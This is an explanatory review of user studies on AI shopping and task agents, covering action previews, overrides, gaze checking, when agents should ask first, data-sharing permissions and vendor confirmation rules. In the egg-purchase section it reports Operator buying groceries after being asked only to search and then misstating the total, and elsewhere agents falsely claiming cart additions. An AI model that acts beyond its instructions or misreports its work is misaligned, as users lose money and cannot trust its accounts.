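People who tried Manus and Operator asked for pause and stop buttons, and some couldn't tell what the agent was doing. In a simpler design for online shops, the assistant fills the cart, a short message describes each action and the reason for it, and the customer can undo anything. Balaskas, Komis and colleagues (2026), in *When Interfaces "Act for You"*, tested this design with 72 people while recording their eye movements. The messages made people trust the assistant much more but barely changed how often they corrected it. The researchers don't report making the assistant err on purpose, so the experiment can't show whether it deserved the extra trust.

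The researchers, most of them at Greek universities, recruited 80 adults aged 18 to 45. They excluded four for poor eye-tracking data and four for failing a manipulation check, which tests whether people noticed the condition they were in. The remaining 72 each did three tasks in a mock online shop with a chat assistant. The assistant only made recommendations in some tasks and acted for the participant in others. Half the participants saw minimal messages throughout, and the other half saw previews with reasons.

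### The coupon task in four versions

In one task, participants had to choose a product, apply a coupon and select a shipping option. The task ended at the order review page, before any payment.

When the assistant only recommended, it named a product, a coupon and a shipping option in the chat, and the cart stayed empty until the participant clicked. Participants in the preview group also saw a list of the steps to take and a short reason based on limits such as price, rating or delivery.

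When the assistant acted, the participant watched it add the product, apply the coupon, select the shipping and move on to the review page. With minimal messages, the assistant only confirmed what it had done, while with previews it also gave its reason and the planned steps. If the product had been a suitcase, the assistant might have said in a preview that it would add the $140 model because it met the price and delivery limits, and would then apply the coupon.

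Participants could undo or change any of these actions. But the paper doesn't describe the assistant ever waiting for approval, so these previews notified participants without requiring them to confirm anything.

### Faster shopping, and more trust with previews

Each column of this table averages 54 tasks by 36 people. Trust, control and unease come from questionnaires after each task.

| | Recommends, minimal messages | Acts, minimal messages | Recommends, with preview | Acts, with preview |
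|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 177 seconds | 150 seconds | 180 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Perceived control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 33.3% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 55.6% |

In the group with minimal messages, people finished sooner when the assistant acted than when it only recommended, but they trusted it less, felt less in control and were more uneasy. In the group with previews, acting saved about as much time, and people trusted the assistant more when it acted. The abstract's general statement that acting lowered trust is therefore true only of the group with minimal messages.

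This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of acting depends on the messages. The next table gives the researchers' estimates, adjusted for the task and the order in which people used the two assistants. The last column is the second column minus the first, with a plausible range for the difference.

| | Effect of acting, minimal messages | Effect of acting, with previews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
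| Trust | −0.35 | +0.61 | +0.96 (0.74 to 1.18) |
| Perceived control | −0.61 | +0.11 | +0.72 (0.42 to 1.02) |
| Unease | +0.75 | +0.66 | −0.09 (−0.38 to 0.20) |
| Time, in seconds | −25.8 | −29.4 | −3.6 (−10.2 to 3.0) |

The differences in trust and control are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for both), but the differences in unease (p = 0.54) and time (p = 0.28) are not.

Previews lowered unease by about half a point whether the assistant recommended or acted. The results tables show this drop, although Balaskas and colleagues write in their abstract that previews "enhanced perceived transparency, trust, and unease", which sounds as if unease rose. Even with previews, people were more uneasy when the assistant acted than when it recommended. The researchers suggest that people can understand what an assistant is doing and still dislike having it act for them. The lack of a pause may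 also have contributed, since one unease question was whether people worried that the assistant might do something unwanted, and a preview without a pause doesn't prevent that.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to accept. The paper reports that every rating used a scale from 1 to 5, yet average trust reached 5.12. If the scale ran to 7, the differences between scores would still be meaningful, but a score of 3.61 would indicate mild distrust rather than mild trust. The timing is also odd. Sessions reportedly lasted 10 to 12 minutes, and the three tasks took about eight of those. That leaves two to four minutes for at least 56 rating questions, the eye tracker setup and a practice run.

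The effect on trust is also very large. When the assistant acted, people with previews rated their trust 1.51 points higher than people without them, a difference of about three standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person from the preview group would report more trust than one from the other group about 98% of the time. Ratings of how well people understood the assistant rose by only 0.87 points. It is strange that a short message would raise trust more than understanding, so the study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of this effect.

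### What an override means

The researchers counted an override when someone removed or replaced the product, undid an addition to the cart, or changed the coupon or the shipping. With minimal messages, the odds of at least one override were about three times as high when the assistant acted (odds ratio 3.03, plausible range 1.34 to 6.88).

Some of that increase probably comes from how the two assistants work. Someone who dislikes a recommendation can ignore it and put another product in the cart. When the assistant has already filled the cart, the same person has to undo its choice, and the software records an override. People may therefore have disagreed with both assistants about equally often.

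Previews hardly changed the number of overrides. When the assistant acted, people overrode it in 31 of 54 tasks with minimal messages and in 30 of 54 with previews. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, previews could lower the share of tasks with overrides by as much as 21 percentage points or raise it by as much as 17.

Even an exact count of overrides wouldn't show whether people were overseeing the assistant well. A good preview should lead people to override more of the wrong actions and fewer of the right ones, and these changes can cancel out. Suppose 10 of the 54 tasks had contained a mistake. Without previews, people might have overridden the assistant in 4 of those tasks and 27 of the other 44. With good previews, they might have done so in 9 and 21. The totals would be 31 and 30, just as in the experiment, even though people had become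 much better at catching mistakes. Bad previews could produce the same totals while leading people to miss most of the mistakes.

Balaskas and colleagues acknowledge that overrides are ambiguous, since people may be correcting an error, expressing a preference or simply staying involved in the decision. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found a similar mix of reasons among people using a web agent. Some stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating steps without making progress. Others realized only while watching that they cared about details such as the brand of toothpaste, and some took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't reverse. An override could also be a sign of delegation regret, the subject of *Assistant or Actor?*, if someone empties the cart because they had wanted only advice.

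The researchers planned an optional measure of whether people's final choices matched the assistant's, but the paper doesn't report it. That measure would have helped distinguish people who rejected the assistant's product from people who only switched to faster shipping.

### Looking at the cart and checking it

The eye tracker recorded where people were looking 60 times a second. The researchers divided the screen into four areas: the chat, the product information, the controls (including the cart, coupon and shipping) and the navigation. They used four main measures:

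- **Gaze share** is the proportion of recorded viewing time that a person spent on the chat.
- **Dwell time** is the total time that their eyes rested on the chat.
- **Verification latency** is the time between an action by the assistant and the moment the person's eyes first rested on the updated cart or controls.
- **Switches** are movements of the eyes between the chat and the controls.

When the assistant acted, previews raised the share of users' gaze on the chat from 28% to 38% and dwell time there from 17.5 to 25.0 seconds. They also cut verification latency from 850 to 523 milliseconds. The researchers interpret this as faster and more efficient checking.

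The first two changes could simply reflect that previews contain more text and take longer to read. The latency result suggests that previews helped people see where to look next. But timing stopped as soon as someone's eyes rested on the cart or controls, even for 80 milliseconds, so a person who glanced at the cart because it was filling up would score well without reading anything. Eye trackers of this type are also accurate only to within about a centimeter on a screen at a normal distance, so they can show that someone looked at the cart but not always which line they read.

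To check an order, a person has to compare the cart with what they wanted. Someone can read "express shipping" and forget that they asked for the cheapest option. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed similar failures when 36 people used an AI agent to write short programs, some of which contained hidden defects. In 35 of 71 attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a test with the wrong output, but in five of those 35 they didn't realize what the evidence meant.

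Dissanayake and colleagues also found that gaze was a poor guide to who caught the defects. People who caught them tended to rest their eyes on fewer points per minute, but the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Code is harder to check than a cart, so these failure rates don't carry over to shopping. But a shopping study would also need to test whether its gaze measures predict caught mistakes.

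The switch counts fit poorly with the claim that previews improved checking. Balaskas and colleagues had predicted that previews would lead to more switches, because they treated movement between the chat and the controls as a sign of checking. When the assistant acted, people with previews switched less often, 9.2 times per task compared with 13.1, so by the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand, they checked less. The researchers call this "streamlined verification", which may be right, since someone who already knows what will happen has less need to look back and forth.

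Paying more attention to the chat can also be risky, because a chat message is only the assistant's account of what is in the cart. If that account is wrong, spending more time on it would just make a shopper more confident in the mistake. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), an assistant told a customer that it had added a cap and a beanie, but its record of actions contained no such addition. The pilot for *When Should Users Check?* included a grocery order in which the agent's final summary didn't match the cart. People may believe such accounts, as did a participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) who read in an agent's log that it had added three items to the cart.

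### Well-founded trust or reassurance

The experiment can't show whether people trusted the assistant more because they understood it better or because a message reassured them. The assistant's actions were fixed in advance, and the researchers leave the study of failures to future work. If the assistant did everything properly, people were right to trust it more, but an assistant that was going to fail on the fourth task would have given them the same friendly experience.

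One of the four questions in the trust questionnaire asked whether people had needed to double-check the assistant, and a yes lowered the score. Part of the rise in trust may therefore mean that people felt less need to check. Checking less saves effort when the assistant is right, but it could cost people money when the assistant has picked the wrong size.

Earlier experiments give some reason to suspect that a cart preview reassures users. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, and in Ding and colleagues' study even random citations raised trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who missed flaws in a model's stated reasoning still gave it high trust ratings. But people in these studies were mostly judging claims that were hard to verify. A cart preview is easier to check because the cart is on the same screen.

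Planting mistakes in some tasks would do much to settle this. The assistant could announce standard shipping and then select express, or preview a product that broke the price limit. If previews give people better-founded trust, their trust should fall in those tasks and they should fix more of the mistakes. A third group could see a preview with an empty reason, such as "I chose this because it suits your request". If that raised trust as much as a real reason did, the real reasons probably raise trust by reassuring people.

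Designers can use previews without waiting for the answer, since the previews added no detectable time and made people less uneasy. Balaskas and colleagues also recommend a one-click undo button and a panel listing what has changed. The panel would be safer if it took its list from the cart rather than from the assistant's message. This evidence would not justify replacing a confirmation before payment with previews.

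### Similar experiments with shoppers

No one appears to have replicated the experiment. In *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants*, Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2025) studied a similar trade-off between efficiency and autonomy, with 484 people and a purpose-built Alexa shopping app. But they examined the first product the assistant recommended, including its brand and price, not whether previews help when an assistant acts.

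Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to including the missing mistakes. They built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip the task to show they disagreed.

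People supervising Operator avoided 10 of the 16 traps more often than people working alone did. The paper's count is 14, but that includes four traps that everyone avoided either way. One trap added an extra item to the shopping cart. Everyone supervising Operator avoided it, compared with 70% of the people shopping for themselves. But Operator also avoided this trap when the researchers tested it without a supervisor, so the supervisors may not have caught anything.

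The results are more useful for the five traps that made Operator stop and ask, because the person then made the decision. These traps included hidden terms and boxes ticked by default. Supervisors avoided them 25% to 82% of the time, depending on the trap, compared with 20% to 46% for people working alone. The figures for individual traps are rough, because only about 11 people faced each trap in each condition. Supervisors did better on four of the five, often by abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected. This protected them even when they hadn't identified the trap, but a cautious supervisor would also abandon some tasks that were going well.

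Supervisors reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. This gap could be due to chance, but people's comments support it. Several had looked only at the product Operator selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and thought they might be too small. A preview of the chosen bags wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the better ones were elsewhere on the page.

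Thirteen participants in Tang and colleagues' study said they had to guess why Operator had made its choices, and one assumed it had bought the cheapest product. If a preview included a reason, such as "cheapest with four stars or more", shoppers would at least know which comparison to check.

Both experiments used invented purchases, and participants in the mock shop could reverse every action for free. With real purchases, what people will let an assistant do depends partly on what a mistake would cost. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people how far they would let a shopping agent go, and the answers changed with the product information available, the price and whether the shop accepted returns. Someone who is comfortable letting an assistant fill a cart may feel differently about letting it buy a suitcase that can't be returned.

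## When people want to be asked first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech had OpenClaw do five everyday jobs and rated it after each one. They mostly didn't mind it searching files or comparing job offers without asking, but they strongly wanted it to ask before it sent an email, even though sending one was the task. A student can't take back an email once a professor has read it, whereas shoppers in the mock store could undo anything the assistant did to their cart.

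The researchers conclude that people care more about whether an action can be undone and whether others will see it than about how much is at stake. The ratings for the email clearly differed from those for the other tasks, but they don't show why.

### Five tasks with OpenClaw

Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used a study computer filled with invented documents. The email went to a test account, so no professor received it. OpenClaw can open and write files, run commands and send messages. The version in the study sent emails without showing them to the user first. Everyone did the tasks in the order shown here.

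| Task | What OpenClaw had to do | Privacy risk | Stakes | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents | Low | Low | Reversible |
| Email | Write to a professor asking for clarification, and send it | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible |
| Job comparison | Compare three internship offers and recommend one | Low | Moderate | Reversible |
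| Schedule | Plan two days around assignments, an exam, a club meeting and a work shift | Low | Low | Reversible |
| Submission check | Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | Moderate | High | Irreversible |

After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| | File search | Email | Job comparison | Schedule | Submission check |
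|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| I trusted it | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| It was useful | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| I understood beforehand what it would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| It needed supervision | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| I wanted it to ask first | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| I wanted to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

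An average of 4.65 among 20 people means that at least 13 gave the highest possible rating. People wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other task. Trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule. The answers about supervision, understanding and checking didn't differ significantly between tasks.

The researchers say that trust depends on the task rather than on the agent. That fits Lee and See's idea of specific trust, but average trust in the other four tasks varied by only 0.15 points. Students therefore treated one task differently, which gives little evidence of how finely people adjust their trust across many tasks.

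Each rating also came from a single question that the researchers wrote for this study. A student who gave the email a low trust score might have doubted that OpenClaw would write it well, or that it would wait before sending it. The mock shop's trust questionnaire had four questions, so researchers could at least check whether the answers were consistent.

### Regretting an action that went well

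The researchers distinguish delegation regret, which can follow even a job done well, from the older problems of system mistakes and "automation surprise". Earlier researchers described automation surprise among pilots who couldn't tell what their cockpit's automation was doing or why.

The remedies differ too. A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes, and a clearer explanation might have helped the pilots, but neither would satisfy a student who knows what the agent sent and wishes they had read it first.

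One student thought it was risky to let OpenClaw send an email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Another said it was "scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". A third admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person reviewed them. This student might have wanted to add or leave out some context.

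The third remark doesn't fit well with the researchers' claim that the agent went beyond what users had authorized. OpenClaw did what the student told it to do, but the student hadn't approved the wording, which didn't exist yet when they gave the instruction. The concern is reasonable, since a manager who tells an assistant to write to a client may still expect to see the letter, but it is a milder complaint than one about an agent that emails somebody on its own initiative.

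The study also had no question about regret. The researchers inferred it from the success ratings and from written comments about the most confusing or risky part of each task. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The agreement is impressive, since they could have complained about the tone or a missing detail instead. But they had been asked to name a risk, so their answers don't show how much the unapproved email bothered them.

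The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the drop in trust may be disappointment with the emails themselves. The paper reports only averages, so we can't test this by checking whether students who gave their email full marks wanted to be asked first just as strongly.

Eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a schedule to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" the extra file. But the average rating for wanting to be asked first during that task was only 2.55. Most of the eight seem to have wanted OpenClaw to tell them about the file without needing their approval, which makes sense because the file was easy to delete.

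Even so, none of the students refused to use OpenClaw again, though nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. At the end, 14 rated it more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier. Fifteen asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. An email preview would have to come with a pause before the email is sent, unlike the previews in the mock shop, which had no pause.

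### Stakes, undoing and being seen

The argument that stakes matter less is based mainly on the submission check. This task had the highest stakes of the five, since a student could hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment, but it was the one where people least wanted to be asked first.

OpenClaw only found a file and reported it, and the student could open the file before handing it in. The "irreversible" label describes the student's next step, handing in the file. The agent had little to ask permission for, except perhaps to look in the folder. We therefore can't infer from the low score how students would feel about an agent that handed in their coursework by itself.

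If the label were accurate, this task would count against the researchers' conclusion, because students would have been relaxed about an irreversible action with high stakes. The researchers avoid this problem by pointing out that the students kept control of the submission. That seems right, but it also means that the email was the study's only irreversible action.

The email differed from the other tasks in several ways. Nothing else left the computer or would have reached another person. It also came second for every student, so it was the first time they saw OpenClaw do more than read files. By the fifth task they may have grown used to this. The researchers acknowledge these problems and claim only that high stakes alone aren't enough to produce the reaction they saw. Even this claim is slightly too strong, since the agent never took the high-stakes step.

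A better test would vary the three things separately. The agent could send a message or save a private note, with or without a way to undo it, about either lunch or a scholarship application. Each participant could do the eight resulting short tasks in a random order. If students still wanted to approve an email about lunch that they couldn't unsend, but not a scholarship note they could delete, the researchers' claim would look much stronger.

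Both reversibility and stakes probably matter, as returns and price both did for the shoppers that Shimizu and colleagues interviewed.

### Deciding what data to share

An agent may need to share a user's passport number or home address before it can book anything, and the user can't take that information back afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), studied when people want a say in what an agent shares. They asked 205 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to imagine training a personal assistant.

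Each participant answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share, such as whether a travel tool could have their passport details. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked next time, withhold it this time but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

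These are the average choices for data that the task needed. The last column is the total for the two "ask me next time" answers, calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100%.

| Subject | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
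| All eight subjects | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

More than half of the time, people wanted the assistant to keep asking. Their answers also varied within a subject. For travel, they gave a weather tool standing permission to get the data it needed 50.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for a cloud drive, which held things like passport scans. A single permission setting for all travel data would be too broad for many of them.

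Choices also varied from person to person. People who had said they worried about privacy in travel chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% overall. Participants under 25 chose it more often than those over 55 (35.0% against 25.5%). People who knew AI tools better also chose it more often.

Requests for unnecessary data made some people more cautious. When the assistant asked only for what it needed, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% when it also asked for things it didn't need. Participants still agreed to many of the unnecessary requests, about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the data was necessary and about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged that it wasn't.

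Sharing too little is harder to identify than sharing too much. Participants withheld a Social Security number in 46.3% of cases and passport information in 54.0%. The researchers count a refusal as sharing too little when the task required the data, but the person may prefer to type the number in themselves. The choices were also hypothetical, so these percentages are a better guide to which data people worry about than to what they would do with an actual booking.

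### Predicting the answer instead of asking

Answering dozens of such questions would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so Wu and colleagues built a model to predict people's decisions. It used OpenAI's o3-mini, which received a person's background, attitudes to privacy and AI, and earlier choices. o3-mini also received predictions based on participants who had made similar choices, when confidence in those predictions was high enough.

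The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always guessing "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data. Without any of the person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less than always guessing "share". With choices from one to four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always share" and "never share" answers. They left out requests to be asked next time, which made up about half of all answers. The model can predict whether a person with a settled preference would say yes or no, but nobody tested whether it can detect when a person wants to decide for themselves.

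The model shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share. An accuracy score counts these errors equally, but their consequences can differ greatly. If the model withholds an address, the user might have to answer one more question, while a Social Security number sent to a dishonest tool could cause the user trouble for years.

For payment details, the model was right only 59.1% of the time. Most of its errors were refusals of requests that people had allowed; it refused 87.5% of these. These figures are rough, since they could come from as few as 22 decisions, but an assistant this cautious would often stop at checkout even when the user would have let it continue.

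Wu and colleagues reduced the errors by having the model decide only when it was confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time but covered just 25.9% of requests, so out of 100 requests it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 for the user. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how annoying the questions are.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

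In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a way for software to weigh the harm of interrupting a user against the harm of acting wrongly. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

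It chose the option with the highest expected utility. To find this, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

- **Acting** is worth *p* × (the value of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (the value of an unwanted action).
- **Doing nothing** is worth *p* × (the value of failing to do something wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (the value of leaving things alone when the user wanted nothing).
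- **Asking** is worth *p* × (the value of asking about a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (the value of asking about an unwanted one).

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to buy our traveler a suitcase. A wanted purchase is worth 10. An unwanted one is worth −40 if the shop doesn't accept returns and −5 if it does. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 1, and the traveler always gives the right answer. The expected values are then:

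- Buying without returns: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40
- Buying with returns: 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5
- Asking: 10*p* − 1

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 1 is greater than 0, that is, when *p* is above 0.1. If the shop doesn't accept returns, buying is better than asking only when 50*p* − 40 is greater than 10*p* − 1, that is, when *p* is above 0.975. If the shop accepts returns, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.8. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.975 if the shop doesn't accept returns, and between 0.1 and 0.8 if it does.

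| Probability that the traveler wants it | Buy, no returns | Buy, returns accepted | Ask | Best choice, no returns | Best choice, returns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | −4.25 | −0.5 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 50% | −15 | 2.5 | 4 | Ask | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 8.5 | 8 | Ask | Buy |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.85 | 8.9 | Buy | Buy |

When the agent is 90% sure that the traveler wants a suitcase, it should buy the suitcase if it can be returned and ask first if it can't.

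The upper limit equals 1 minus the ratio of the burden of asking to the loss from an unwanted purchase. The value of a wanted purchase doesn't affect this limit, because the traveler gets the suitcase whether or not the assistant asks first. A purchase's usefulness is therefore a reason to skip the question only if waiting for the answer has its own drawback, such as missing a sale.

Whether the agent should ask can also depend on how much the question disrupts the user. If the traveler is driving and an interruption counts as a loss of 4, the agent should never ask about a returnable suitcase. It should buy when *p* is above one third and otherwise do nothing. For a nonreturnable suitcase, it should still ask when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9. Horvitz similarly notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else.

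The rule also helps explain why the student who told OpenClaw to send an email then wished it had paused. The agent could be almost certain that the student wanted to send an email, but less certain that they wanted those exact words. If it were 95% sure of the wording, and the values were the same as for the suitcase that can't be returned, sending would be worth 7.5 and asking 8.5.

Designers can also reduce the need to ask by making actions easier to undo. If a mail program holds each message for a minute and lets the user cancel it, an unwanted email does less harm, so an agent can act with less certainty. An agent can also do only part of the job. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish. An email agent could write a draft without asking, and ask only before sending it.

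Wu and colleagues' model was 94.4% accurate on its confident predictions. If we treat that figure as the probability that the user would agree to share, it is below the 97.5% required when the loss is as large as in the first shop, so the agent should ask even when the model is confident. For data that could do little damage, 94.4% would be high enough to share without asking.

All of this depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real agent. The students' ratings suggest that an unapproved email is worse than an unannounced file, but not whether it is twice as bad or eight times as bad. LookOut dealt with this partly by letting users set the values themselves, or choose the probability at which it would start asking and the probability at which it would start acting. Horvitz doesn't report testing whether this made users happier with the program's choices.

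The example also assumes that people read the question. If the traveler approved half of all unwanted purchases without looking, perhaps out of habit, asking about the suitcase that can't be returned would be the best choice only between 0.7 and 0.95. Below 0.7, the agent should do nothing, because asking would no longer protect the traveler enough.

### A dozen eggs for $31

An agent can also fail to follow its own sensible rule about asking first. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

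Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. It also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority and 25 cents for a bag, which brought the total to $31.43. It then wrongly told Fowler that it was $19.68.

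OpenAI's rule at the time was that Operator should ask before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, Operator did stop for another reporter. It was ready to pay for groceries, a laptop and flights, but waited for permission, and it asked whether it could substitute a different brand of plant-based hot dogs. Two reporters' tests can't show how often Operator failed to ask, but a user who had seen it stop several times might reasonably have expected it to stop again.

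Fowler's complaint is partly delegation regret and partly ordinary annoyance at a bad purchase. He had asked Operator only to search, so it exceeded its instructions much more clearly than OpenClaw did with the students' emails. But it also bought eggs that cost more than twice as much as the ones it had already found. The case would have been a clearer example of delegation regret if Operator had bought him a bargain and he had still been annoyed.

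Fowler saw logging in as only part of the search, but it made the purchase possible. This is a good reason for a product to treat access to a site and permission to spend money there as separate decisions.

How much a user loses from an unwanted purchase also depends on who pays for it. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that there are "no standards around where liability sits" when an agent buys something its user didn't intend. Another said that if his agent bought the wrong blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. If shops agree to such refunds, the user may only have the bother of returning the item, while the shop bears the rest of the loss.

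### When current agents ask and when they hand over

OpenAI has since retired the product that replaced Operator, according to its *ChatGPT agent*. ChatGPT now does similar work in a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two separate permissions. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. It also asks before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed. Under these rules, Fowler could have allowed ChatGPT to use Instacart without also approving the purchase of eggs.

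Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks before using a connected app, such as an email account. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the options include asking every time, reading without asking, and taking low-risk actions without asking. Some apps also offer a setting that allows everything. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example.

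The low-risk setting comes close to what the students wanted, and to Horvitz's rule, because it reserves questions for actions that could do more harm. OpenAI still has to decide what counts as low risk. It lists creating a file among the actions that may need review, but the students had little desire to approve the schedule that OpenClaw saved.

Another OpenAI rule fits the case of the student who had already said "send". *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, with whom and why, and asks for confirmation immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The user can then judge the actual information rather than a general plan to share some.

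Other companies take different approaches to when an agent should ask first. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says that its agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This rule is easy to understand, but it treats a calendar entry the same as an email to a client. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* says that people can write their own rules, such as requiring the bot to ask before sending any external email, and advises them to keep each rule narrow. It warns against rules like "allow everything in the browser", because websites change.

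According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may have the user take over a step, rather than just approve it, to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation for sending messages, submitting forms and scheduling events. Taking over is more work than clicking "approve", but the user sees the shop's own checkout page and its total, so Fowler would have had a chance to notice the fees.

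A confirmation rule is weaker if it depends on the model to ask, as Operator's apparently did. Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for its dots, adds a check that doesn't. OpenAI's *Release notes* say that the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the payment with something like Face ID or a fingerprint, which the model can't supply. Wallet might not have stopped the egg purchase, however, because Operator used a card that Fowler had saved with Instacart. As Ortiz reports, dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, so cards saved on those sites may still be a risk.

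Users can also pause a dot at any time and choose what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Pausing helps only if the user is paying attention, and Fowler wasn't when Operator bought the eggs. Because these agents keep working after the user has left, they have to ask before making a payment and wait until someone answers.

Handing control to the user can fail for more mundane reasons. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over the browser when ChatGPT asked, in some cases because the interface had frozen. If that happens at a checkout, the user avoids an unwanted purchase but may have to start the order again by hand.

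## Checking agents' work and how habits change

When an agent has acted without asking, its user can still check its work. Most agents provide an action record, which lists the steps they took and why. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't help them find more errors. Over time, people also let agents do more without approval. Usage data can't yet show whether they have learned when to check or have stopped checking.

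### Why a long action record is hard to check

All three studies used Microsoft's agent, Magentic-UI. Its action record contains the plan, a description of every action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company tried the agent. They knew other agents but not this one. Each ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people supervise an agent while they are busy. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults:

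| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

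A complete record of an agent's work lists many small choices like these among ordinary clicks and scrolls. Nine of the 12 participants found the material too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. But a short summary such as "compared ticket prices" would have left out the estimated price.

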